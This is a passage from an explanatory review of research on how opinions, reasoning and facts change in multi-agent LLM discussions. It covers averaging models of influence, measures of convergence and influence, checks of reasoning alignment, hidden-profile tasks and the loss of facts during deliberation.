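where the x's are the current opinions and the w's are agent i's weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later added a pull towards the agent's first opinion. In their model, the next opinion is s times the weighted average plus (1 − s) times the first opinion. The number s is the agent's susceptibility, and s = 1 gives DeGroot's model.

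The table works through one update for three agents, with a susceptibility of 0.8 for the last column.

| Agent | First opinion | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Next opinion, DeGroot | Next opinion, Friedkin–Johnsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

For example, C's next opinion under DeGroot is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.49. Friedkin–Johnsen adds a pull towards C's first opinion, which lowers this to 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.43. If the DeGroot update repeats with the same weights, all three agents settle on 0.71. This is an average of their first opinions, with 63% of the weight on A's, 17% on B's and 20% on C's, so the DeGroot weights also determine each agent's long-run influence. If the Friedkin–Johnsen update repeats instead,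 some disagreement remains.

To analyse a real discussion, a researcher looks for the weights that best reproduce the recorded opinions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits these weights for groups of five agents that discussed an invented person called Noah for 20 rounds. Each agent began with a different assigned attitude, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and a separate program scored how positive each message was.

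In groups of identical agents, DeGroot's model fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly and Mistral Large worst. The average susceptibility in the Friedkin–Johnsen fits was between 0.82 and 0.98, which would mean that first opinions had little lasting influence. However, the measure of fit was the total squared error, which doesn't account for how much the opinions changed. Almost any averaging rule will fit a group that agrees at once and then keeps the same opinion. Once the group agrees, its opinions also give no information about the weights, because every weighted average of identical opinions is the same.

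Influence weights estimated from a single conversation deserve little trust, as the fits for one mixed group show. DeepSeek's estimated weight on Qwen2.5 was 0.76 under DeGroot and zero under Friedkin–Johnsen, while GPT-4o mini's weight on Llama 3.3 was 0.01 and 0.42 respectively. The estimates came from separate discussions with different prompts, since agents in the Friedkin–Johnsen discussion also saw their first opinions again. He and colleagues caution that different starting attitudes might have produced different patterns.

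### When opinions leave the starting range

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it or lower than the lowest, so no agent in the example above can go above 0.90 or below 0.20, whatever the weights. The pull towards first opinions doesn't change this, because those opinions lie within the same range.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) found that real discussions often break this rule. Three copies of a model read a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for the most likely diseases. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw one peer's previous answer and explanation, then updated its own. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three models. In one run, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, even though no agent had started near 0.93.

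To explain such runs, they added a hidden "anchor", an opinion that the agent moves towards regardless of what its peers write. Suppose an agent and its peer both give a diagnosis a probability of 0.60. Averaging the two opinions leaves the agent at 0.60. If its anchor is 0.95 and it moves 30% of the way there each round, its next opinion is 0.60 + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.705.

An anchor makes the model more flexible, so it will nearly always fit past data better. The researchers therefore estimated the parameters from two runs of a case and predicted the changes in the third. In the middle rows of the table, a score of 1 would be a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative score is worse.

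| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above the starting range | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Prediction score, DeGroot | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Prediction score, Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Prediction score, hidden anchor | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |
| Runs that ended with the correct diagnosis in first place | 43% | 57% | 57% |

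The anchor clearly helped only for Llama, and the averaging models predicted poorly for all three. Llama's opinions moved the most, but it was right least often, so a large rise in confidence doesn't show that a discussion is making progress.

Pokharel and Dantu describe the anchor as the agent's internal belief, but acknowledge that they inferred it from the answers, not from the model's internals. An agent might also become more confident because the prompt asks it again, which a no-peer control could reveal. Or it might treat a peer's agreement as new evidence. Starting from even odds, two independent observations that each favour a diagnosis by 60 to 40 give combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. This reasoning is sound for independent observers, but copies of one model reading the same symptoms are far from independent.

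These results make influence weights harder to interpret. Suppose agent B moves from 0.60 to 0.70 because it was prompted to reconsider, while a peer is at 0.90. In a fitted averaging model, the change will count as that peer's influence.

An agent's belief can move away from a peer's. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured this in 73,080 short exchanges with eight open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each exchange gave the model a stated degree of belief in a claim, usually followed by a peer's degree of belief, and recorded the model's updated belief. The updated belief was outside the range between the two initial beliefs in 22% to 68% of exchanges, depending on the model. When the initial beliefs were at least 30 points apart, the model moved away from its peer 5% to 24% of the time.

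If an agent at 0.50 reads a peer at 0.80 and moves to 0.44, the peer's weight is −0.06 / 0.30 = −0.2. The standard models don't allow negative weights, so a fit may give zero. A zero can therefore mean that the agent ignored its peer or that it was repelled. Some of the apparent repulsion may be drift, because the language models changed their stated beliefs even without a peer.

### Whether the network matters

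In DeGroot's model, the pattern of who reads whom determines how fast a group agrees. Dhayalkar tested this with groups of 12 language model agents arranged in a ring, a star, a small-world network (mostly local links with a few long ones) or a network linking every pair. Changing the arrangement moved a model's average final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. Groups of Llama-3.1-8B ended with an average belief of 14% in false claims, compared with 73% for groups of Qwen2.5-7B.

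Dhayalkar then simulated groups of 10,000 agents using the update rules measured in the short exchanges. Network connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the agents' final beliefs. Message wording mattered much more. With everything else identical, switching between neutral, assertive, hedged and verbose messages shifted the final average belief by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model.

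The study's title claims more than these experiments can show. Each agent read one neighbour per round, so a denser network gave it more possible partners but never a larger majority at once. In the previous section's experiments, the number of agreeing peers mattered a great deal. The messages also contained little beyond a stated degree of belief, and a network could matter more if agents had different facts to pass on. For small discussions among identical agents with the same information, the results still suggest checking the model and the prompt before redesigning the network.

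### Similar words and fewer ideas

Many discussions have no numerical opinions to track, so researchers measure how similar the messages become. One common score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that two texts share. Another method turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and measures the distance between embeddings, which is meant to be smaller when the texts have similar meanings.

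*Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) analyzes 7,500 discussions in which groups of two, three or five different models had to agree on a short label for the theme of an online comment. Word overlap generally increased over the rounds, and the models' language became more assertive. The paper also estimates the labels' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. This fell from 7.66 to 0.42 with five models and from 7.94 to 0.64 with three, but hardly changed with two. A value below 1 is difficult to interpret as a range of ideas. Near-identical labels can lower this kind of estimate on their own, so the fall may partly reflect copied wording.

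Two of the discussions show why a person needs to read the transcript to judge convergence. In one, the first labels included "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" and "Gendered Representation in Mining Media", and all five models settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", a reasonable summary of their proposals. In the other, labels such as "Criticizing Enabling Culture" and "Misguided Compassion" gave way to "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which lost some of the original distinctions. Word overlap rose in both discussions, but more in the second.

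Parfenova and colleagues also compared each model's message with every other model's message from the previous round, and treated high similarity as a sign of influence. But models that describe the same comment will write similar things even without influencing each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used a better baseline. They had two models argue opposite sides of controversial topics for 20 turns, and compared these debates with ones in which each model faced a copy of itself.

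Across 17 pairings, two models' final messages were on average 23.6% closer together when the models debated each other than when each debated a copy of itself. The figure ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. The movement was often one-sided. Claude Haiku moved on average 0.27 of the way from its usual endpoint to its partner's, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way. The models also moved substantially in directions that led towards neither endpoint, so compromise between two starting styles doesn't fully describe a debate.

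Similar text doesn't guarantee similar opinions. Grok's messages came to resemble its partners', but its stated position on the topic remained different from theirs. A system that uses the similarity of messages to detect agreement could therefore miss a disagreement.

Discussions can also drift away from the question. Claude Haiku was the model most likely to comment on the conversation itself, and Ko and Geiping found that other models did so more when talking with it than with copies of themselves. An operator can look for drift by measuring how similar each message's embedding is to the question's. A low similarity score is only a reason to read the message, because a sound calculation may share few words with the question. A high score doesn't show that a message is useful, since an agent that merely repeats the question will get one.

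### Predicting one agent's words from another's

Similarity has no direction, so it can't show which agent followed the other. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) proposes a directional measure, semantic transfer entropy. It measures how much one speaker's past text helps to predict another speaker's next text, beyond what can be predicted from the rest of the conversation.

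A separate language model reads the transcript and estimates the probability of the words the second speaker actually wrote. It does this twice, once with full access to the conversation and once with the first speaker's earlier messages hidden while it predicts those words. The measure is the average difference

log₂ p(next text, given all past text) − log₂ p(next text, given all past text except the first speaker's).

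If the typical probability of each token is 1/8 with the messages and 1/16 without them, the difference is −3 − (−4) = 1 bit per token. A difference of zero means the first speaker's messages didn't help predict the tokens.

In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the persuader's messages provided 1.70 bits per token about the other person's replies. The other person's messages provided only 0.05 bits per token about the persuader's replies. In recorded counselling sessions, therapists' messages provided 1.62 bits about clients' replies when experts had rated the session poor, and 0.76 when they had rated it good. Goodall and colleagues suggest that good therapists follow the client's lead instead of steering.

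The measure captures influence on what someone writes, even when their conclusion doesn't change. For example, the reply "Is agent 2 right that 48 / 1.2 is 40? No" is easier to predict after reading agent 2's message, even though the writer rejects the claim. In the charity conversations, several persuasive techniques were associated with lower scores, personal stories most of all, perhaps because they don't make the reply easier to predict.

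If two peers make the same argument, perhaps because one copied the other, hiding either one leaves the argument in view, so both may score close to zero even if the argument decided the outcome. The researchers developed a second measure that separates overlapping contributions from unique ones, but tested it on student essays. It would be harder to apply to discussions, where each message may already contain material from earlier ones.

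### Scoring the process separately from the outcome

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, combine several measures into a framework for questions without a known answer, such as city planning. Each agent gives its position in every round, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and another language model rates its reasoning from 0 to 1. Four scores then describe the process:

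- Engagement is the average size of the agents' changes of position, each multiplied by the rating of the accompanying reasoning.
- Responsiveness reflects how often agents move closer to the rest of the group's previous average position, again taking the reasoning into account.
- Influence asymmetry is 0 if all agents attract others towards their positions equally and 1 if only one agent does.
- Balance is high when disagreement shrinks gradually, and low when it disappears in one round or repeatedly rises and falls.

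Separate scores measure whether any agent would gain by departing from the outcome and how well the outcome serves each agent. Pitre and colleagues report that the process scores matched human judgments better than consensus or a model's overall rating did. On questions with known answers, better process scores were associated with more correct results, especially where the group recovered from a wrong initial majority.

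No score is safe to use alone. Suppose disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of the positions, falls from 1.6 to 0.4. If it falls in three equal steps, the largest step is a third of the total and balance is about 0.67. If it falls all at once, balance is close to 0, even when one agent has presented a decisive proof. A group in which no agent changes position scores 1 for balance but 0 for both engagement and responsiveness.

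The influence score also depends on timing. If A and B stand at 2 and C moves from −2 to 0, A and B get equal credit, even if C read only A's argument or changed its mind on its own. The asymmetry score in this case is 0.37. Equal influence is also not always desirable. It makes sense when agents represent different residents of a city, but Xu and colleagues' groups were more accurate when the strongest agent had more influence. The operator needs to decide which situation applies before treating a high asymmetry score as a fault.

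### Why following is not the same as influence

Agents with the same training can notice the same mistake at different times. Suppose two agents both start with a wrong answer and each has a 40% chance per round of noticing the mistake, regardless of what the other writes. In the first round, both notice with probability 0.16 and exactly one does with probability 0.48. If they continue until both have noticed, they notice in different rounds in 0.48 / (0.16 + 0.48) = 75% of discussions. In each of those transcripts, one agent corrects itself and the other appears to follow.

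Shared evidence has the same effect. If the software gives every agent a new document after round 1, they may all move towards the same answer without persuading one another. Goodall and colleagues note that transfer entropy can be interpreted causally only if no such hidden factor affects both speakers, the conversation's statistical patterns stay stable, and the language model predicts the text well enough. Those patterns are unlikely to stay stable in a discussion that is converging.

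An operator with several saved discussions of the same question can estimate how often agents appear to follow each other by chance. The operator pairs each agent with one from another run, whose messages it can't have read, and counts how often the first seems to follow the second. If agents seem to follow their real peers no more often than this, the question itself probably explains the pattern. The comparison works best when the runs used the same models, prompts and number of rounds.

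If the software shuffled the speaking order for each discussion, an operator can compare how often the group adopted an agent's standalone answer when that agent spoke first and when it spoke last. Any consistent difference is an effect of the order, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. If the agents are still available, researchers can also use the transcript to choose which step to test. *Introspecter*, a tool for diagnosing failed debates, marks suspected failure points and lets researchers change an agent's state there and rerun the rest of the discussion.

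## How to check whether agreement rests on shared reasons and complete evidence

Agents that agree on an answer may disagree about why it is right, or may all have missed a fact that would change it. An operator can't detect either problem from the final vote or a count of changed answers. The operator has to read what the agents wrote and check whether their reasons are compatible and whether they still had the important facts when they decided.

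### Same answer, incompatible reasons

*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example of agents that agree without sharing reasons. Three agents recommend atropine, the standard first treatment, for a patient whose heart is beating too slowly. The first says the drug stimulates beta-1 receptors, the second that it blocks M2 muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. Only the second explanation is right. Inhibiting acetylcholinesterase would tend to slow the heart further, so the third agent's explanation is a reason not to give the drug.

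All three agents give the correct answer, but two of them give false explanations for it. Those two may have recalled that atropine is the usual treatment and then written an explanation to fit, since a model's written reasoning does not necessarily reflect what produced its answer. Their mistakes could do more harm in a follow-up question, such as what to give if atropine fails.

To detect such cases automatically, Wang and Yang developed a score for reasoning alignment, the degree to which agents that give the same answer also give compatible reasons. The calculation has four steps:

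1. The software takes the agents that voted for the majority answer and splits each rationale into steps. It uses numbered or bulleted points where there are any, and sentences otherwise.
2. It compares every step from one agent with every step from another. A separate model estimates the probability that the two steps contradict each other. If this is above 0.7, the pair of steps scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the similarity of their embeddings, which is at most 1.
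3. Each step keeps only its best match, meaning its highest score with any step in the other rationale.
4. The software averages the best matches for each of the two agents, averages the two results, and then averages over all pairs of agents. Finally, it converts the result from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1.

Contradictions need a separate test because a statement and its negation can have very similar embeddings, as with "The drug speeds up the heart" and "The drug does not speed up the heart."

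Suppose agents A and B each give two steps. Both first say that the patient needs atropine. A then says that the drug stimulates beta receptors, while B says that it blocks muscarinic receptors. The scores might be as follows.

| | B's step 1: give atropine | B's step 2: it blocks muscarinic receptors |
|---|---|---|
| A's step 1: give atropine | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A's step 2: it stimulates beta receptors | 0.3 | −1 |

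A's best matches are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. B's are 0.9 and 0.4, which average 0.65. The pair's score is the average of the two, 0.625, or about 0.81 after rescaling. The −1 is not included in the averages because each of the contradictory steps has a better match elsewhere. The score would be the same if the two second steps were unrelated, with a similarity of 0.2. Two agents can therefore score well while contradicting each other on the point that matters most.

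### What debate did to the agents' reasons

Wang and Yang tested the score on 500 four-option exam questions from MedQA and 499 questions from MedThink-Bench with three to ten options each. They had three copies of Qwen2.5-72B debate each question for one round. They then repeated the test with a structured format that required agents to state each reason as a claim with a named ground. The table shows the average similarity of the best-matched steps and the share of matches that the software counted as contradictions.

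| | MedQA, similarity | MedQA, contradictions | MedThink-Bench, similarity | MedThink-Bench, contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format, before debate | 0.801 | 10.4% | 0.801 | 14.4% |
| Standard format, after debate | 0.787 | 3.5% | 0.769 | 5.4% |
| Structured format, before debate | 0.835 | 11.7% | 0.836 | 13.7% |
| Structured format, after debate | 0.912 | 9.8% | 0.914 | 12.7% |

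In the standard format, debate removed more than 60% of the contradictions, but the explanations became slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this the "consistency illusion". They suggest that agents drop the steps their peers dispute without replacing them with steps that everyone accepts. The drop in similarity was negligible on MedQA and small on MedThink-Bench. It was much larger when they repeated the MedThink-Bench test with Llama-3.3-70B, though on only 100 questions.

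The change has other possible explanations. The first prompt told agents to think step by step, but the request that followed their peers' responses asked only for an answer, so agents may have explained themselves less the second time. The study also lacks a control in which agents revise without seeing peers' responses, so the act of revising may itself have caused the change.

The fall in contradictions is also uncertain because the software can score a question only if at least two agents give the same answer. On MedQA, it excluded 0.4% of questions before debate and 15.2% afterward. If the excluded questions were the hardest ones, where agents contradict each other most, the contradiction rate would fall even if debate had no effect on the rest. Wang and Yang checked this by assuming that every match on an excluded question was a contradiction. This raised the rate after debate from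 3.5% to 18.2%, above the 10.8% for agents that never communicated. That assumption is extreme, and a milder one gave 4.6%, but an operator should always report the excluded questions alongside the rate.

The number of exclusions is puzzling because the group's accuracy after debate was 84.2%, or 421 of 500 questions. If the group had no majority answer on 76 questions and those counted as wrong, it must have been right on 421 of the other 424, which is hard to believe of a model that normally scores about 84%. Some exclusions may instead have been responses with no readable answer or explanation.

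### How well the score matches human judgment

Three medically trained annotators rated the alignment of 50 pairs of rationales from 1 to 5. Their ratings were close to one another's but correlated at only 0.26 with the automatic score, which is barely distinguishable from no correlation with 50 pairs. Wang and Yang note that the pairs covered a narrow range of scores, from 0.76 to 0.98, which tends to weaken a correlation. However, agents that agree on an answer usually score in that range, so an operator using the score would have the same difficulty telling good pairs from bad.

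The annotators also found less misalignment than the atropine example might suggest. Even the lowest-scoring third of the pairs were rated 4.0 on average, which the instructions defined as substantially aligned.

Another check included agents that had chosen different answers. Their rationales still scored between 0.83 and 0.95, because two explanations of the same medical question share much of their vocabulary. GPT-4o judged the same pairs as a whole and gave them only 2 or 3 out of 5. The automatic score therefore mostly measures whether agents discuss the same things in similar words. It may help people choose which rationales to read first, but a high score doesn't show that the reasons are compatible.

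### Requiring a claim, a ground and a stance

In the structured format, every reason pairs a claim that could be false with a ground, which must be a specific medical fact, mechanism or guideline. When agents read their peers' responses, they must agree with, disagree with or extend their peers' claims. An agent that disagrees must give a ground of its own. Agents are instructed not to change an answer just because others disagree.

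In one example, a patient's fasting blood glucose is 140 mg/dL on two occasions. An agent claims that this meets the criteria for diabetes, citing the guideline threshold of 126 mg/dL. It then disagrees with a peer who prefers insulin, arguing that insulin is not the first treatment for an uncomplicated case. In the standard format, two agents might say only that the "clinical picture" supports the drug metformin and that they agree with each other's reasoning.

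The structured format made the explanations more similar, partly because an agent that must respond to a peer's claim will usually repeat some of it. Removing the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" before scoring reduced the effect by only 6% to 10%, so these labels were not the main cause, but this test did not remove the repeated content. Better evidence comes from GPT-4o, which rated the alignment of agreeing agents at 4.86 out of 5 in the structured format and 4.50 in the standard one.

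Structured debate showed no sign of improving the answers. Compared with standard debate, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.4% on MedQA and from 41.5% to 39.1% on MedThink-Bench. With Llama, it fell from 47% to 43%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but all three are in the same direction. MedThink-Bench also lists the reasoning steps that experts consider necessary. Agents working independently covered 88.8% of those steps, compared with 80.2% after standard debate and 85.6% after structured debate, so the structured format prevented only part of the loss.

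The structured format may be more useful for exposing mistakes. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the lowest alignment in each condition. On MedQA, contradictory premises were the main problem in 2 of 50 answers after standard debate and 12 of 50 after structured debate. On MedThink-Bench, the counts were 1 and 15. In one case, two agents wrote that resistance in the blood vessels falls when a patient goes into shock from blood loss, when in fact it rises. Both agents corrected themselves before choosing the right treatment. A reader can check a specific claim like this one more easily than a general remark about the clinical picture.

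### When different reasons are a strength

The same analysis classifies "complementary reasoning", in which agents reach an answer by different but compatible routes, as a severe failure. It accounted for 23 of the 50 cases on MedQA and 18 on MedThink-Bench after standard debate. Calling it a failure seems wrong. In the concert problem from the 2023 study, one agent might divide 48 by 1.2 and get 40, while another checks that 40 plus 20% of 40 is 48. Their agreement is more reassuring than if both had done the same division, because a single mistake is less likely to affect both methods. *HCP-MAD* (2026) relies on a similar idea. It stops a discussion early when two differently built agents agree at the start, because such answers were usually correct in its experiments.

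Copying inflates the alignment score. If two agents paste a peer's explanation into their own responses, the three explanations will align almost perfectly, although the group has only one line of reasoning. The score is therefore easier to interpret for round 0, before agents have seen each other's responses.

An operator should look for reasons that can't all be true, since reasons can differ without conflicting. With three agents, a person can list the claims each one needs for its answer and compare them. If two claims conflict, the operator should find out which is false and whether the answer still follows without it. In the atropine case, a pharmacology reference would show which claim is false, and the recommendation would still follow from the second agent's explanation alone.

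### Facts that only one agent has

Group members can give compatible reasons and still leave out decisive evidence. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In these tasks, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, while facts scattered among the members reveal the right one when combined. The members don't know which of their facts the others lack.

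*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) uses the example of four village leaders who must choose where to evacuate. West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | West City has hotels ready with supplies |
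| Everyone | East Town offers shelter and volunteers |
| Everyone | North Hill has a usable school, but it lacks privacy |
| Everyone | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Agent 3 | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

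North Hill looks like the worst choice from the shared facts alone. The first two private facts together show that the bridge will soon flood, and the other two show that fire is blocking the route through the tunnel, so the driveway to North Hill is the only route left. No single private fact is enough to reach this conclusion. For example, a high river alone doesn't close a bridge, and a release of water may be harmless if the river is low.

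People find such tasks hard too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. In Li and colleagues' experiment with 24 groups of four people, 12.5% of participants chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% afterward, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start. On the same three tasks, the share of GPT-4.1 agents choosing correctly rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents with all the facts.

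### HiddenBench

To test more models, Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They designed three themselves, adapted five from earlier research and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share, before any discussion. Of the 200 tasks generated, 57 met both conditions.

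Across 15 models, an average of 30.1% of agents chose the right option after discussing facts that were split among them, whereas a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, while GPT-5-nano did not improve. Models that did well on the tasks when working alone did not reliably do well in a group.

The researchers then examined whether the discussions failed because an agent never mentioned its private fact or because the group heard the fact and didn't use it. They compared four arrangements on 18 of the tasks.

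| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the facts mentioned so far after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents follow a structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When every fact was available, both models nearly always chose correctly, so most of the failures came from facts that nobody mentioned. Agents tended to discuss what they all knew and settle on an option before anyone mentioned the private facts. They may also withhold a dissenting answer on such tasks, as in the hiring experiments, but here even an agent that spoke freely might not have realised that the others did not know its fact.

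The structured protocol begins with two exchange rounds. In each round, every agent gives one or two facts that bear on the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The protocol doesn't tell agents that their information differs, but asking for an objection to the leading option directs them to their private facts, because the shared facts support that option. The protocol also raised the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%.

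Milder changes helped less. On the first three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%. Longer discussions did not consistently help: accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Adding one agent told to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, perhaps because the Gemini agents were already exchanging the facts they needed.

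The improvements in the table may be larger than an operator would see elsewhere. With ordinary discussion, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark but only 17.3% here, which suggests that these 18 tasks were unusually hard for it. Each agent in the generated tasks had just one private fact, which two rounds of sharing could easily reveal. An agent with a hundred pages of documents would have much more trouble choosing what to mention. The ordinary prompt also limited messages to one or two sentences, which gave agents little room to list facts.

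The tested models are also more than a year old. Mansuri and colleagues, whose tests included newer models, reported large gains from discussion on HiddenBench, perhaps because each message their agents sent had a set place to reveal a private fact.

The same study offers a way to separate the two kinds of failure. An operator with test tasks can count how often the agents reveal enough facts to determine the answer, and how often they then answer correctly. If they reveal enough in 50% of discussions and are right in 80% of those, accuracy will be about 40%, provided that they rarely guess correctly without the facts. Better reasoning could add at most ten percentage points, so the operator has more to gain from getting the agents to reveal the facts.

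### Facts that disappear during discussion

A fact can also enter the discussion and then drop out. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on questions without an agreed answer: 710 personal dilemmas from Reddit, where readers had disagreed about whether the writer was in the wrong, and 1,044 controversial news stories.

GPT-5 split each story into short facts, about 12 per dilemma and 16 per news story. It marked more than half of the facts as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned position, yes or no, and wrote an opening message that mentioned all its facts. The agents then discussed the issue for three rounds. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts still appeared in the latest messages.

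Fact retention for the group is the share of the original facts that at least one agent still mentions. The table shows it for critical facts after the third round. Each agent read all the others in the full network, but only its immediate neighbours in the chain.

| | Dilemmas, full network | Dilemmas, chain | News, full network | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
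| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

Almost every fact appeared in the opening messages, so the groups lost facts during the discussion. In the worst case, GPT-4.1 groups lost more than 72% of the critical facts. The remaining facts were, on average, more general than the lost ones.

An agent that rewrites its own opinion several times tends to shorten it, so some facts would be lost even without peers. Wan and colleagues ran a no-peer control with GPT-4.1 on the news stories. It lost 19.2% of the critical facts over three rounds, compared with 67.8% in the full network, so reading and answering peers caused most of the loss. One likely reason is that the prompt asked for a single paragraph, which in a discussion had to address several other opinions as well as the agent's own facts. GPT-4.1 also writes more briefly than the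 other two models. In a separate test, its news summaries averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen still kept only 59.8% of the critical facts in news stories. This is close to the 56% average of the three models' separate results, so the mixed groups may have done better than GPT-4.1 alone simply because they included models that write longer messages.

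The study's retention score for individual agents looks much worse than the group's, but it is harder to interpret. It divides the number of original facts an agent still mentions by the number of distinct facts in its original set and latest message combined. Suppose an agent starts with four facts, keeps all four and adds four that it learned from peers. Its score is 4/8, or 50%, although it has forgotten nothing. The group's score is a better measure of whether facts survived.

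### Falling disagreement

Wan and colleagues measured disagreement with stance entropy. If p is the share of agents that answer yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy of the agents' answers is 1 when they are evenly split, 0.81 when three out of four agree and 0 when they are unanimous. In GPT-4.1 groups, it fell steadily over the three rounds on both sets of questions and in every network, so the agents were agreeing more while basing their answers on fewer facts.

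The fall in entropy is weaker evidence of a problem than the loss of facts. The agents did not choose their opening positions, so some may just have returned to the answer the model would normally give. When asked directly, without a discussion, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as the group's final majority in 72% to 76% of cases. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions more varied but had little effect on how many facts they kept, so a final report that lists both positions could still lack the facts behind them.

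### Whether an unrepeated fact is really lost

An agent might leave out a fact because everyone has already read it, yet still take it into account, as people in meetings often do. In that case, low retention would show only that the messages became shorter.

Whether this objection holds depends on what the software includes in the next prompt. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, an agent saw the question, its own previous message and the latest messages from the peers it could read, but not the original facts or earlier rounds. Once a fact had disappeared from all the latest messages, an agent could use it only if the model knew the story from training. The agents had explicit instructions to keep their facts and the details of the event, so they were not free to assume that repetition was unnecessary.

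The objection is still partly valid for the last round. In the full network, GPT-4.1 agents read second-round messages that contained 43.5% of the critical facts in news stories, then wrote final messages that contained 32.2%. The agents could have considered the missing facts before leaving them out. The objection is stronger for a system that keeps the whole conversation in the prompt, because every fact remains available even if no agent repeats it.

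Wan and colleagues also tested whether losing facts did any harm. They had GPT-5 judge whether the facts that remained anywhere in the group would seriously mislead a reader about the issue. GPT-5 judged that they would in 31.0% of the dilemmas and 33.9% of the news stories after the first round, and in 64.5% and 58.4% after the third. These rates depend on a model's opinion of what is misleading. People who checked the related labels for critical facts agreed with them 76.7% of the time, so such judgments are far from exact.

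A second test used about 100 dilemmas on which human readers had been nearly unanimous and a single model gave the right judgment with the full story. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. The result shows that a group can fail where one well-informed model succeeds. It doesn't show that lost facts were responsible, because the agents began with only part of the story and an assigned position, which was sometimes wrong. It would have been more informative to compare the final majority with the agents' initial vote, or discussions that lost many facts with those that lost few.

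The clearest sign of harm came when the researchers gave one agent a false claim about a news story and told it to argue against the others' position. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs. GPT-4.1 had recognised every such claim as false when given the full article, so the articles contained the facts needed to reject them. By the end of the discussion, only 19.3% of the critical facts remained in the other agents' messages.

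Losing facts may cause problems later even when it doesn't harm the current answer. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, asked GPT-4o agents to reconstruct a patient's record and answer a medical question. When the researchers divided reliable facts among the agents instead of giving every agent all of them, the score for the reconstructed record fell from about 88% to 58%. Answer accuracy fell much less, from 94.3% to 87.8% on one set of questions and from 91.0% to 79.7% on another. Most questions depended on only a few of the facts.

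The researchers then took 100 cases in which the group had answered correctly although its record still contained false information, and used each record to write a broader treatment plan. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct record. Some of these differences might also appear between two plans written from the same record, but a correct answer does not guarantee that the group's record is safe to reuse.

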